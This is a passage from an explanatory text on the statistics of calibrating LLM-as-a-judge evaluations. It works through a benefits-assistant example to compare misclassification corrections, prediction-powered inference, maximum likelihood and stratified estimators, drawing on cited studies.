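Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A script generated conversations in which the customer spoke five to nine times, and reviewers read the full transcripts. In one batch, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring faults that the reviewers confirmed. When the batches were pooled, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate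 defects.

The figure is the catch rate of the check that could block a release, not of the language model judge. That check ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes led the check to fail a conversation. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming the order, and 113 of those counted against "brand voice", because the scoring form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. For the benefits assistant, the calibration set must therefore test whichever verdict goes into the headline score, after any code has processed what the language model wrote.

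The study can't provide a value for J because it counted recurring faults rather than single answers and didn't measure how often the check would fail a good conversation. The script also deliberately produced many difficult conversations, so the catch rate might be higher with ordinary customers. The faults the check missed most often were those that only showed up across several turns, such as "confirm my order" when the order was three turns back. That finding should still carry over. A judge that sees only the last answer can't properly mark a reply to "and if I go part-time?" either.

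### Finding what drives the errors

Once the evaluator knows that the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers, she will want to know what those answers have in common. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose fitting a regression model to the marks. For accept-or-reject marks, a simple version would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{grader} + \beta_2\,\text{system} + \beta_3\,\text{length}$$

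The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others fixed, so the model can separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the system that writes them. Adding a term for each pairing of grader and system would show whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. The models are Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for each coefficient.

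In the paper, an imaginary researcher grades answers from 1 to 10 and compares her grades with those of automated graders. In one example, a standard agreement statistic falls below zero, but the regression shows that most of the disagreement comes from the human giving consistently higher grades. Agreement rises substantially once that offset is removed. A researcher may be able to fix a constant offset by rewording the judge's instructions, while random disagreement would need a different remedy.

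The benefits evaluator could study specificity by fitting such a model to the wrong answers alone. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers that are 100 words long, and the length coefficient is 0.5 per extra 100 words. At 200 words the odds of acceptance rise from 0.43 to 0.71, so the judge would accept about 41%. Length may not cause the error, because long answers may contain subtler mistakes. She could test whether it does by padding some short wrong answers with harmless text and running the judge again.

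All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover biases built into the data but aren't evidence about the biases of real judges. The benefits evaluator also has only 100 wrong answers. If she split them into 50 long and 50 short, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points in the judge's acceptance rate could easily be chance. She might still find a strong bias, or the query types on which the judge is weakest, but not small effects.

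### Errors in the human labels

We have assumed so far that the specialists' marks are right. But wrong answers are scarce, so even a small rate of human error can badly distort the measured specificity. If a single specialist marked the same 1,000 random answers, 860 correct and 140 wrong, she might fail 3% of the correct answers and pass 10% of the wrong ones. Of the answers she marked "incorrect", 126 would be wrong and about 26 would be correct.

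The judge rejects 60% of the 126 answers that are wrong, but only 3% of the 26 correct answers that the specialist marked wrong. Its measured specificity is therefore about 76 out of 152, or 50%, when the true value is 60%. Measured sensitivity falls only from 97% to 96%. J falls from 0.57 to about 0.46, mostly because the judge accepts correct answers that the specialist marked wrong.

That calculation assumes that the specialist and the judge make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can be in the opposite direction. Suppose the specialist's only mistakes are passing 14 wrong answers that quote last year's allowance, and the judge accepts all 14 too. She then marks 126 answers incorrect, the judge rejects 84 of them, and specificity appears to be 67%.

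If the evaluator knows the specialist's error rates, and the errors are independent, she can work backwards. Among the 110 answers that the judge rejected, let $x$ be the number that are truly wrong. The specialist would mark 90% of these as incorrect, along with 3% of the rest, and she marked about 76.4:

$$0.90\,x + 0.03\,(109.8 - x) = 76.4$$

This gives $x = 84$. The same calculation for all 1,000 answers gives 140 wrong ones, and 84 out of 140 is 60%. The correction is only as accurate as the specialist's error rates, which the evaluator would need to learn by having a panel re-mark a sample with more time and better sources.

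Using more markers prevents much of the problem. If three specialists each have the error rates above and err independently, a majority wrongly fails only about 0.3% of correct answers and wrongly passes 2.8% of wrong ones. Measured specificity would then be about 59%. Using two markers, and a third only when they disagree, gives the same verdicts with less work. Neither method corrects mistakes that all the markers share.

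Zhang and colleagues show that even careful people can miss many defects. Two annotators independently marked 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores or notes. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had caught a genuine defect that the other had missed. The annotator who flagged 9 missed almost half of what the other found. People also report faults that aren't there. In another batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a verification step designed to refute them confirmed 85 and rejected 22.

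When benefits specialists disagree, the evaluator should find out why before counting votes. Sometimes one of them has missed a footnote, and pointing it out resolves the disagreement. If one specialist is stricter than the others, a regression with a term for each specialist will show it, and the specialists can then agree on a common rule and re-mark the affected answers.

Other disagreements remain because the plan documents are ambiguous. A third vote produces a label for such an answer, but another panel might have voted differently. It is better to keep these answers and calculate the error rates both ways, because dropping them would make the calibration set easier than the test. Suppose that 10 of the 100 answers marked incorrect in the constructed set were disputed, and that the judge had accepted 8 of them. If all 10 count as correct instead, specificity rises from 60% to 64%, sensitivity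 falls from 97% to 96%, and J rises from 0.57 to 0.61. Here the dispute matters less than sampling error. If it had mattered more, marking further answers wouldn't have helped until the plan's owner had decided what the clause means.

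## Correcting the score for the judge's errors

The benefits evaluator has a headline score of 88.8% and, from the calibration set, the judge's sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.60. These three numbers are enough to estimate the assistant's true accuracy on the test questions, provided the judge errs at the same rates on the test answers as on the calibration answers.

### From acceptance rate to accuracy

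The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up $\theta \times \text{sensitivity}$ of all answers, and incorrect answers that it accepts make up $(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$. The headline score $p$ is the sum:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

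Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p = \theta J + (1-\text{specificity})$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

For the benefits assistant this is

$$\frac{0.888 + 0.60 - 1}{0.57} = \frac{0.488}{0.57} = 0.856$$

or 85.6%, about three points below the headline score. The judge would accept 40% of the answers even if all of them were wrong, so the formula first subtracts 0.40. If all the answers were correct, the judge would accept 97%. The whole range of true accuracy, from zero to 100%, therefore moves the headline score by only 57 points, and dividing by 0.57 stretches it back to full size.

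The same result as estimated counts for the 2,000 test answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,661 | 51 | 1,712 |
| Incorrect | 115 | 173 | 288 |
| All | 1,776 | 224 | 2,000 |

The correction improves the accuracy estimate for the whole test but doesn't change any individual verdict, so the evaluator still doesn't know which 115 of the 1,776 accepted answers are wrong.

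The formula comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

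### When the score is too high and when it is too low

Subtracting $\theta$ from both sides of the equation for $p$ gives the headline score's average error:

$$p - \theta = (1-\text{specificity}) - \theta\,(2 - \text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity})$$

The error is zero when

$$\theta = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2 - \text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}}$$

For the benefits judge, this is 0.40/0.43, or 93.0%, the balance point given earlier. On average, the headline score is too high when true accuracy is below this point and too low when it is above.

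The evaluator can tell whether the correction will raise or lower the headline score by comparing that score with the balance point. If J is positive, the headline score is on the same side of the balance point as the true accuracy, but J times as far away. The benefits score is 4.2 points below the balance point of 93.0%, so the corrected accuracy is 4.2/0.57 = 7.4 points below it, or 85.6%, as before.

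A strict judge has a much lower balance point. For the hypothetical stricter judge from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, the balance point is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. That judge would accept about 74.2% of the benefits assistant's answers, and the correction would raise the score to 85.6%. The two judges' headline scores would differ by more than 14 points on the same answers.

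*Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case of this kind from eBay's product search, where the judges were people. Paid assessors judged the top three results for each of 3,426 queries and marked 62.6% of the results relevant. An in-house expert rechecked 143 of these verdicts. The assessors had accepted 43 of the 59 results the expert considered relevant and rejected 67 of the 84 the expert considered irrelevant. These counts give a sensitivity of 0.73, a specificity of 0.80 and a corrected score of 80.5%, nearly 18 points above the raw score. The standard error was about 9 points because so few verdicts were rechecked.

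Correcting with the same error rates raised the second batch's score from 63.9% to 82.8%. Before correction, the improvement between the batches looked statistically significant, with a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.011. After correction, Goldberg and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.841 and concluded that there was no significant change. That conclusion looks too pessimistic, because their calculation treats the errors in the two corrected scores as independent. Both scores depend on the same 143 rechecks, so a mistake in the estimated rates would move both in the same direction. If the assessors' error rates were the same for both batches, the p-value would be about 0.02. The paper points out that, with a single pair of error rates and a positive J, the formula can't change which of two scores is higher.

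### Impossible results

Given the benefits judge's error rates, the headline score should lie between 40% (if every answer is wrong) and 97% (if every answer is correct). Outside that range the formula gives impossible results, such as a corrected score of 101.8% for a headline score of 98%.

An overshoot that small could easily be chance. The estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true value may well be 98% rather than 97%. Evaluators usually report such a result as 100%. Goldberg and colleagues show that an evaluator also gets exactly 100% if she chooses the accuracy and error rates that make all the observed counts most probable, while keeping accuracy between zero and one. Her sensitivity estimate changes too, because she now treats all 2,000 test answers as correct and pools them with the 200 correct answers in the calibration set. That gives (1,960 + 194)/2,200,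 or 97.9%.

Rounding a negative score up to zero can also hide a real problem. If the headline score were 25%, the formula would give −26%. The judge accepted 40% of the wrong answers in the calibration set, with a standard error of 4.9 points, so we would expect it to accept about 40% of the test answers even if they were all wrong. Chance is a poor explanation for a rate as low as 25%. More likely, the judge is treating the test answers differently from the calibration answers, and the evaluator should find out why before reporting a corrected score. Edwards and colleagues likewise take an impossible result as a sign that the assumed rates may be wrong or may not apply to the new sample.

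In their HIV example, the estimate of specificity depends on one false positive among 32 people. If there had been two, the corrected prevalence would have been −1.0%, which is impossible. With none, it would have been 5.7%, slightly above the raw figure.

### Dividing by a small J

Because the formula divides by J, a judge with a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. Suppose a weak judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.15, so that J is 0.10. It would give the benefits assistant a headline score of about 93.6%. With the exact error rates, the formula would still return 85.6%, but the evaluator has only estimates:

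| Error in estimated sensitivity | Corrected accuracy, benefits judge | Corrected accuracy, weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points too low | 89% | 107% |
| None | 86% | 86% |
| 2 points too high | 83% | 71% |

An error of one point in the headline score becomes 1.8 points after correction with the benefits judge and 10 points with the weak one. The lowest J in Fiedler's case study, 0.094, would make it nearly 11 points. Other estimators work better when J is low, but Fiedler advises treating all estimates from such a judge with more caution instead of just switching methods.

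Correcting the score can therefore make it less accurate. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Greiner, which showed that the corrected score can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Mean squared error counts both bias and random variation. Near the balance point, the raw score has almost no bias to remove, so the correction mostly adds random variation. But an evaluator can't assume the score is near that point without first estimating the judge's error rates.

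Dividing by an estimated J also introduces a slight bias of its own. For the benefits score it is less than a tenth of a point. Lee and colleagues work out when this bias is smaller than the raw score's, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$ and a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The set needs more than about

$$\frac{2q}{(2q-1)^2}$$

answers, which is 3 when $q$ is 0.9 and 110 when $q$ is 0.55. This is a low bar because it concerns only the average over many repetitions. Keeping the random error in a single correction small takes far more answers.

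When J is exactly zero, no correction is possible. A judge that accepts everything gives a headline score of 100% whatever the true accuracy, and the formula gives 0/0. A judge that tosses a coin has the same problem, with a headline score of about 50%. A larger calibration set would only confirm that J is zero, so the evaluator needs a different judge or human marks.

A judge with a negative J is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Rogan and Gladen wouldn't have called such a procedure a test, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula still works. An evaluator who finds a clearly negative J should probably check first whether someone has swapped the labels.

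### When only one overall error rate is known

Evaluators often know only the judge's overall rate of disagreement with people. Suppose a supplier had told the benefits evaluator that the judge was wrong about 8.3% of the 2,000 test answers, without giving its sensitivity or specificity.

Each wrong answer that the judge accepts adds one answer to the headline count, and each correct answer that it rejects removes one. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that it wrongly accepts, $r$ the share that it wrongly rejects, and $e$ the overall error rate. Then

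$$p - \theta = a - r, \qquad a + r = e$$

The true accuracy on those answers differs from the headline score by at most $e$, because the gap is widest when all the errors are of one kind. For the benefits assistant, the true accuracy must lie between 80.5% and 97.1%.

That range is wide, and it is tempting to narrow it by assuming that the errors are balanced. But "balanced" could mean that the judge makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, or that it errs at the same rate on correct and incorrect answers. Equal numbers would cancel out, leaving the score at 88.8%. Equal rates would make sensitivity and specificity both 0.917, and the formula would give

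$$\frac{0.888 + 0.917 - 1}{0.834} = 0.965$$

| Assumption about the 8.3% | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| All errors are wrong answers accepted | 80.5% |
| Errors as measured on the calibration set | 85.6% |
| Equal numbers of errors in each direction | 88.8% |
| Equal error rates on correct and incorrect answers | 96.5% |
| All errors are correct answers rejected | 97.1% |

Assuming that the judge errs at the same rate on correct and wrong answers overstates accuracy by 11 points. Correct answers are so common that, at equal rates, about 160 of the judge's 166 errors would be rejections of correct answers. The measured rates imply 51 such rejections and 115 acceptances of wrong answers.

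The limits also hold only if the 8.3% error rate applies to the same answers as the headline score. On the calibration set, which has a larger share of incorrect answers, the judge was wrong about 46 of 300 answers, or 15.3%. An error rate from the supplier's own benchmark could be just as misleading for the benefits test.

Judges with similar overall error rates can err in opposite directions. The statute judge in *Beyond Case Law* was wrong about 11.7% of answers, and its score was about ten points too low. A lenient judge of the programming feedback from Singapore, wrong about 9% of the time, would give a score about two points too high. An evaluator who has only the overall rate must therefore find out the direction of the errors. This may not require new marking, because whoever calculated that rate must have had both the judge's mark and a human mark for each answer. The evaluator can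 ask the supplier for the four counts (correct and incorrect answers, each accepted or rejected) and how it chose the answers.

### A test on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the correction on real verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which users prefer its response. The formula is the same, except that "users preferred this model" replaces "correct".

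The researchers studied six models from 2023 and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of responses as the users. For each model, they measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a random 10% of the pairs, corrected the model's win rate on the other 90%, and compared the result with the users' votes. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias closer to zero for each. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for every corrected win rate. Coverage is the share of splits in which the interval contained the win rate according to the users.

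| Model | Win rate by users' votes | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 points |
| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 points |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 points |

The intervals have good coverage but are wide. The bias averages near zero over 100 splits, but an evaluator gets only one corrected score, which may be inaccurate. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 differ by 6.4 points, much less than the length of either model's interval.

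Random splitting also makes the test easier than most real uses, because the judge's error rates on the calibration pairs and the test pairs differ only by chance. An evaluator who measures the rates on one month's answers and applies them to the next month's cannot assume this.

With three other judges, the researchers checked how often the scores put all six models in the same order as the users' votes. The paper reports rank correlations (Kendall's τ), from which it is possible to work out how many of the 15 pairs of models were in the wrong order on average:

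| Judge | Pairs in wrong order, raw | Pairs in wrong order, corrected | Whole order right, raw | Whole order right, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs for calibration | 0.4 | 0.2 | 61% | 75% |

With Gemini-3-Flash, the correction raised how often the order was entirely right from 0% to 37%, but it reduced the average number of pairs of models in the wrong order only from 1 to 0.8. With GPT-4.1, the correction made the order worse. The raw scores already had the models nearly in the right order, and the noise from estimating error rates on 10% of the pairs outweighed the bias that the correction removed. The correction helped when 40% of the pairs were used for calibration. The raw order was less accurate then than with 10%, probably because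 fewer pairs were left for the test.

The order could change only because the researchers estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model. Separate estimates protect against a judge that is more lenient towards one model than another, but they also add a different random error to each model's score.

### More than two grades

Some judges give more than two marks, like the one in the university-policy study, which scored answers from 0 to 2. The correction then needs a confusion matrix $M$. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the share of answers with true grade $b$ to which the judge gives grade $a$. If $\mathbf{t}$ lists the true share of each grade and $\mathbf{s}$ lists the judge's shares, then

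$$\mathbf{s} = M\mathbf{t}, \qquad \mathbf{t} = M^{-1}\mathbf{s}$$

With two grades, this reduces to the formula above. An evaluator who wants an average grade should correct the share of each grade before averaging. Goldberg and colleagues do this for search results graded as highly, partly or not relevant. The average alone isn't enough for the correction, because different mixtures of grades can have the same average and the judge may err differently on each grade.

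The number of error rates grows quickly with the number of grades. Two grades need two rates, three need six, and six need thirty. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that gave 1,000 items one of six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and tended to choose the middle ones. They estimated the error rates from 200 further items and averaged the results over ten runs. For "weak accept", the true count was 250, the judge's was 312 and the corrected one was 265. The correction clearly helped for four of the six grades. For "weak reject", with a true count of 300, the judge's count was 22 too high and the corrected count was 20 too low. The reported standard error implies that a single run's corrected count for that grade would typically vary by about 37, which is more than the bias the correction was meant to remove.

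Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades before applying the correction. If the benefits evaluator had added a "partly correct" grade, she would have had to estimate six error rates from the same 300 calibration answers. Counting partly correct answers as incorrect would have reduced the six rates to two, but her specialists and the judge would both have had to follow that rule.

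## Choosing an estimator, or human labels alone

The formula in the last section, which we can call the misclassification correction, combines a few human marks with many judge verdicts by using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Other methods use the same data differently and are often more precise, but several give badly wrong estimates with a calibration set like the benefits evaluator's, where a third of the answers are incorrect. Since she has already paid specialists to mark answers, she could also leave out the judge and report the average of the specialists' marks. All the estimates below describe accuracy on the test questions, before any reweighting to the deployment shares.

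### Prediction-powered inference and its relatives

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the headline score and adds the average difference between the human and judge marks on the calibration set. Let $p$ be the headline score, $h$ the share of calibration answers that humans marked correct, and $g$ the share that the judge accepted. Then

$$\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p + (h - g)$$

In the constructed example, the specialists passed 200 of the 300 calibration answers (66.7%) and the judge passed 234 (78.0%). The judge's pass rate was therefore 11.3 points too high, and subtracting that from the headline score of 88.8% gives 77.5%.

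This is eight points below the misclassification correction's 85.6%. PPI assumes that the judge is as generous on the test answers as on the calibration answers. But a judge can wrongly accept an answer only if the answer is wrong, and the calibration set has far more wrong answers than the test. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, PPI's average error is

$$(1 - J)(\theta_{\text{cal}} - \theta_{\text{test}})$$

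where the two $\theta$s are the shares of correct answers in the calibration set and the test. For the benefits assistant this is 0.43 × (66.7 − 85.6), or −8.1 points.

The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human average instead and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates:

$$\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = h + \lambda\,(p - g)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the human average, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the value with the smallest variance in large samples is

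$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

where $n$ is the number of test answers, $m$ the number of calibration answers, $a_1$ the share of accepted answers that are correct, and $a_0$ the share of rejected answers that are correct. If the verdicts carry little information, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are close together and the estimate stays near the human average. In the benefits calibration set, $a_1$ is 82.9% (194 of 234) and $a_0$ is 9.1% (6 of 66), so $\lambda$ is 0.64 and the estimate is 73.6%.

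Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive an estimator from the efficient influence function (EIF). An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest variance attainable in large samples. The EIF estimator replaces each judge verdict $v$ with $\mu(v)$, the average human mark for answers with that verdict, and then adds the average remaining error on the calibration set:

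$$\theta_{\text{EIF}} = \text{average of } \mu(v) \;+\; \text{calibration average of } \big(\text{human mark} - \mu(v)\big)$$

With only two verdicts, the second part is zero. Averaging the first part over the test answers gives

$$\theta = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0 = 0.888 \times 0.829 + 0.112 \times 0.091 = 0.746$$

or 74.6%. Chen and colleagues include the calibration answers in that average too, which gives 73.6%, the same as PPI++. The two methods can differ more when the judge gives grades or scores, because PPI++ assumes that human marks rise in a straight line with the judge's score. In a simulation with three judge categories and an uneven relationship, estimating a separate human average for each category gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

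### Maximum likelihood, with limits on the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood looks for the accuracy, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ that together make all the observed counts most probable. For the benefits data, the quantity to maximise is

$$\begin{aligned}&194\log(\theta s) + 6\log(\theta(1-s)) + 40\log((1-\theta)(1-t)) \\ &+ 60\log((1-\theta)t) + 1776\log p + 224\log(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

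with $p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-t)$. The first four terms come from the calibration set and the last two from the test.

The maximum is at an accuracy of 73.6% and a specificity of 0.43, although the judge rejected 60 of the 100 wrong answers. Because $\theta$ appears in the calibration terms, the method treats the split of 200 correct to 100 wrong answers as evidence about the assistant's accuracy, and then has to distort the error rates to fit the test results. Removing $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ from the first four terms moves the maximum to 85.6%, the same estimate the misclassification correction gives.

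*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates, using constrained maximum likelihood to keep sensitivity and specificity within stated intervals. These intervals could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but the paper computes them from the same human marks, as 75% credible intervals (ranges that contain the rate with 75% probability, starting from a uniform prior). For the benefits judge, they would be about 0.95 to 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.54 to 0.65 for specificity. Specificity can no longer fall to 0.43, but the estimate rises only to about 78%, because the 200-to-100 split still lowers it.

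If the limits exclude the true rates, the resulting bias remains however many labels the evaluator collects, but the reduction in variance matters less as labels accumulate. The method therefore suits small samples best. Shen and colleagues also work out which mistakes distort the accuracy estimate most when the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values. For a system that is right 86% of the time, a small mistake in sensitivity distorts the estimate about six times as much as an equal mistake in specificity, because there are about six times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

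### What must stay the same

Here are the results of all the methods on the same 300 calibration answers and 2,000 judge verdicts:

| Estimator | What must match between calibration and test answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | Share of correct answers | 66.7% |
| PPI++ | Human average minus $\lambda$ times the judge's acceptance rate | 73.6% |
| Unconstrained maximum likelihood | Share of correct answers, sensitivity and specificity | 73.6% |
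| Accuracy given the judge's verdict (EIF) | Share correct among accepted answers and among rejected ones | 74.6% |
| PPI | Average human-minus-judge difference | 77.5% |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | As for unconstrained, with the true error rates inside the limits | about 78% |
| Misclassification correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 85.6% |

Deliberately adding wrong answers to the calibration set violates every row's condition except the last. Adding typical wrong answers doesn't change the judge's specificity, but it lowers the share of accepted answers that are right, which is why that share is 83% in the calibration set and about 94% in the test.

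Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. They kept the true accuracy of 1,000 test answers at 50% and varied the share of correct answers among 200 calibration answers from 25% to 75%, with 10,000 repetitions. The human average, PPI and the estimator based on accuracy given the verdict were all biased whenever the calibration share differed from 50%. The misclassification correction stayed unbiased, but only because the judge had the same error rates in both sets. When 75% of the calibration answers are correct, these settings imply average estimates of 75% for the human average, 60% for PPI and 66% for accuracy given the verdict, compared with the true 50%.

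A random calibration sample from the test answers would fix the other estimators. So would weighting the answers, if the evaluator knows how likely each one was to enter the calibration set. Suppose the specialists had marked 700 random answers, found 600 correct and 100 wrong, and kept all the wrong ones but only a random 200 of the correct ones. Each correct answer in the set then counts three times, and the weighted human average is 85.7%. If the judge's counts are as before, the weighted versions of PPI and accuracy given the verdict are also 85.7%.

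In that case, however, the evaluator already has 700 random human marks, whose plain average has a standard error of only 1.3 points. Weights are more useful when she can set the selection rates before anyone marks an answer. For example, she could draw one exception in five and one routine look-up in twenty, then give each exception a weight of 5 and each look-up a weight of 20. If nobody recorded how the answers were chosen, she can't calculate the weights from the 300 marks alone.

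### Which estimator is most precise with random labels

With a random calibration sample, all the corrections aim at the same number, and the question becomes how widely they scatter around it. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$, the EIF estimator and unconstrained maximum likelihood are equally precise for accept-or-reject marks. PPI is less precise, and the misclassification correction is less precise still, unless the judge is perfect. Using their formulas with the benefits judge's error rates, a true accuracy of 85.6%, 2,000 judge verdicts and 300 random human labels gives these standard errors:

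| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human average | 2.0 points |
| PPI | 1.8 points |
| PPI++, EIF or maximum likelihood | 1.6 points |
| Misclassification correction | 2.8 points |

The misclassification correction does badly because it uses the human marks only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence from a random sample that about 86% of the answers are correct. Leaving out that evidence is a sensible precaution only when the sample isn't random.

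Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated sets of 2,000 answers, of which humans had marked about 20, 100 or 200. The judges' sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and true accuracy ran from 10% to 90%, with 1,000 repetitions of each combination. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the 90% intervals from PPI++ and EIF were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. With both rates at 0.6, the misclassification correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and EIF. The correction was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels. A judge with both rates at 0.6 has a J of only 0.2, so the tenfold difference is a poor guide to how the correction would perform with the benefits judge, whose J is 0.57.

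They also used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes. They treated a random 10% as the calibration set and repeated the split 1,000 times. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Estimator | Average width of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| PPI++, EIF, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
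| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Misclassification correction | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless. With 41 to 49 random human votes alone and a win rate near 50%, an ordinary 90% interval is about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision even to the best intervals in this comparison, and using them with untuned PPI made the estimate worse.

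Shen and colleagues compared constrained maximum likelihood with PPI++ and EIF on two real datasets. They estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and how often Alpaca 7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the constraints reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% on both tasks, most clearly when human labels were scarce. Adding about 10% more random labels would give a similar 9% reduction.

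This is a modest gain for a method that can introduce bias. The paper's theory covers fixed error rates but not intervals that come from the same marks as the estimate. Its experiments measure bias, variance and mean squared error, but they don't show how often a lower bound built on the method would hold. The benefits evaluator needs such a bound, so constrained likelihood suits her better as a second estimate than as her main one.

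### Dividing the answers into strata

A stratified estimator applies one of these methods separately within groups of answers and then averages the results. For PPI++ the formula is

$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\big[h_k + \lambda_k(p_k - g_k)\big]$$

where $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of the test answers and the other symbols have their earlier meanings within that group. The estimator's condition must now hold within each group instead of across the whole set. Stratifying by query type would therefore repair a calibration set with too many exceptions. It wouldn't repair one with too many wrong answers within each type, as when the evaluator has deliberately looked for mistakes.

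The groups can also be based on the judge's confidence. Shen and colleagues split the answers into three equal groups this way and estimated the judge's error rates separately in each. The stratified version of constrained likelihood reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on toxic comments and by more than 30% on unsafe responses when labels were few. The second reduction is equivalent to having over 40% more labels. Much of the benefit of modelling the judge's errors may therefore come from letting its error rates vary between answers.

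Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, ask how much of this benefit an evaluator can get just by choosing which answers people mark. Their basic procedure sorts the answers into ten bins by judge score, draws a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human marks, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The judge's scores affect which answers people mark but never enter the average, so a misleading score can't bias the result.

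They tested it on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with human labels for a quarter of the items. Compared with sampling that ignored the scores, the procedure cut mean squared error by 7% to 38% across the preference tests, and by more than half for at least ten of the 19 systems. Adding a linear correction of the PPI++ kind reduced the error by only a further 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible coefficients, which an evaluator could calculate only by labeling every item.

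But each bin needs enough labels. With 100 labels, one preference dataset had 40 strata, 30 of which had only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better than ten.

Labeling more answers from the bins where the judge seemed uncertain was riskier than sampling each bin in proportion to its size. Across the 19 systems, the results ranged from half the mean squared error to 72% more. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top bin, so that bin got 5 labels instead of 25, even though only 77% of its answers were good by the human standard. The benefits judge might cause the same problem, since it accepts 40% of wrong answers.

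That judge only accepts or rejects, so its verdicts divide the answers into two strata. The evaluator could have people mark 266 accepted answers and 34 rejected ones, chosen at random within each group, and weight the two averages by 88.8% and 11.2%. The standard error would be about 1.6 points, the same as for PPI++ with random labels.

### Is the judge worth using?

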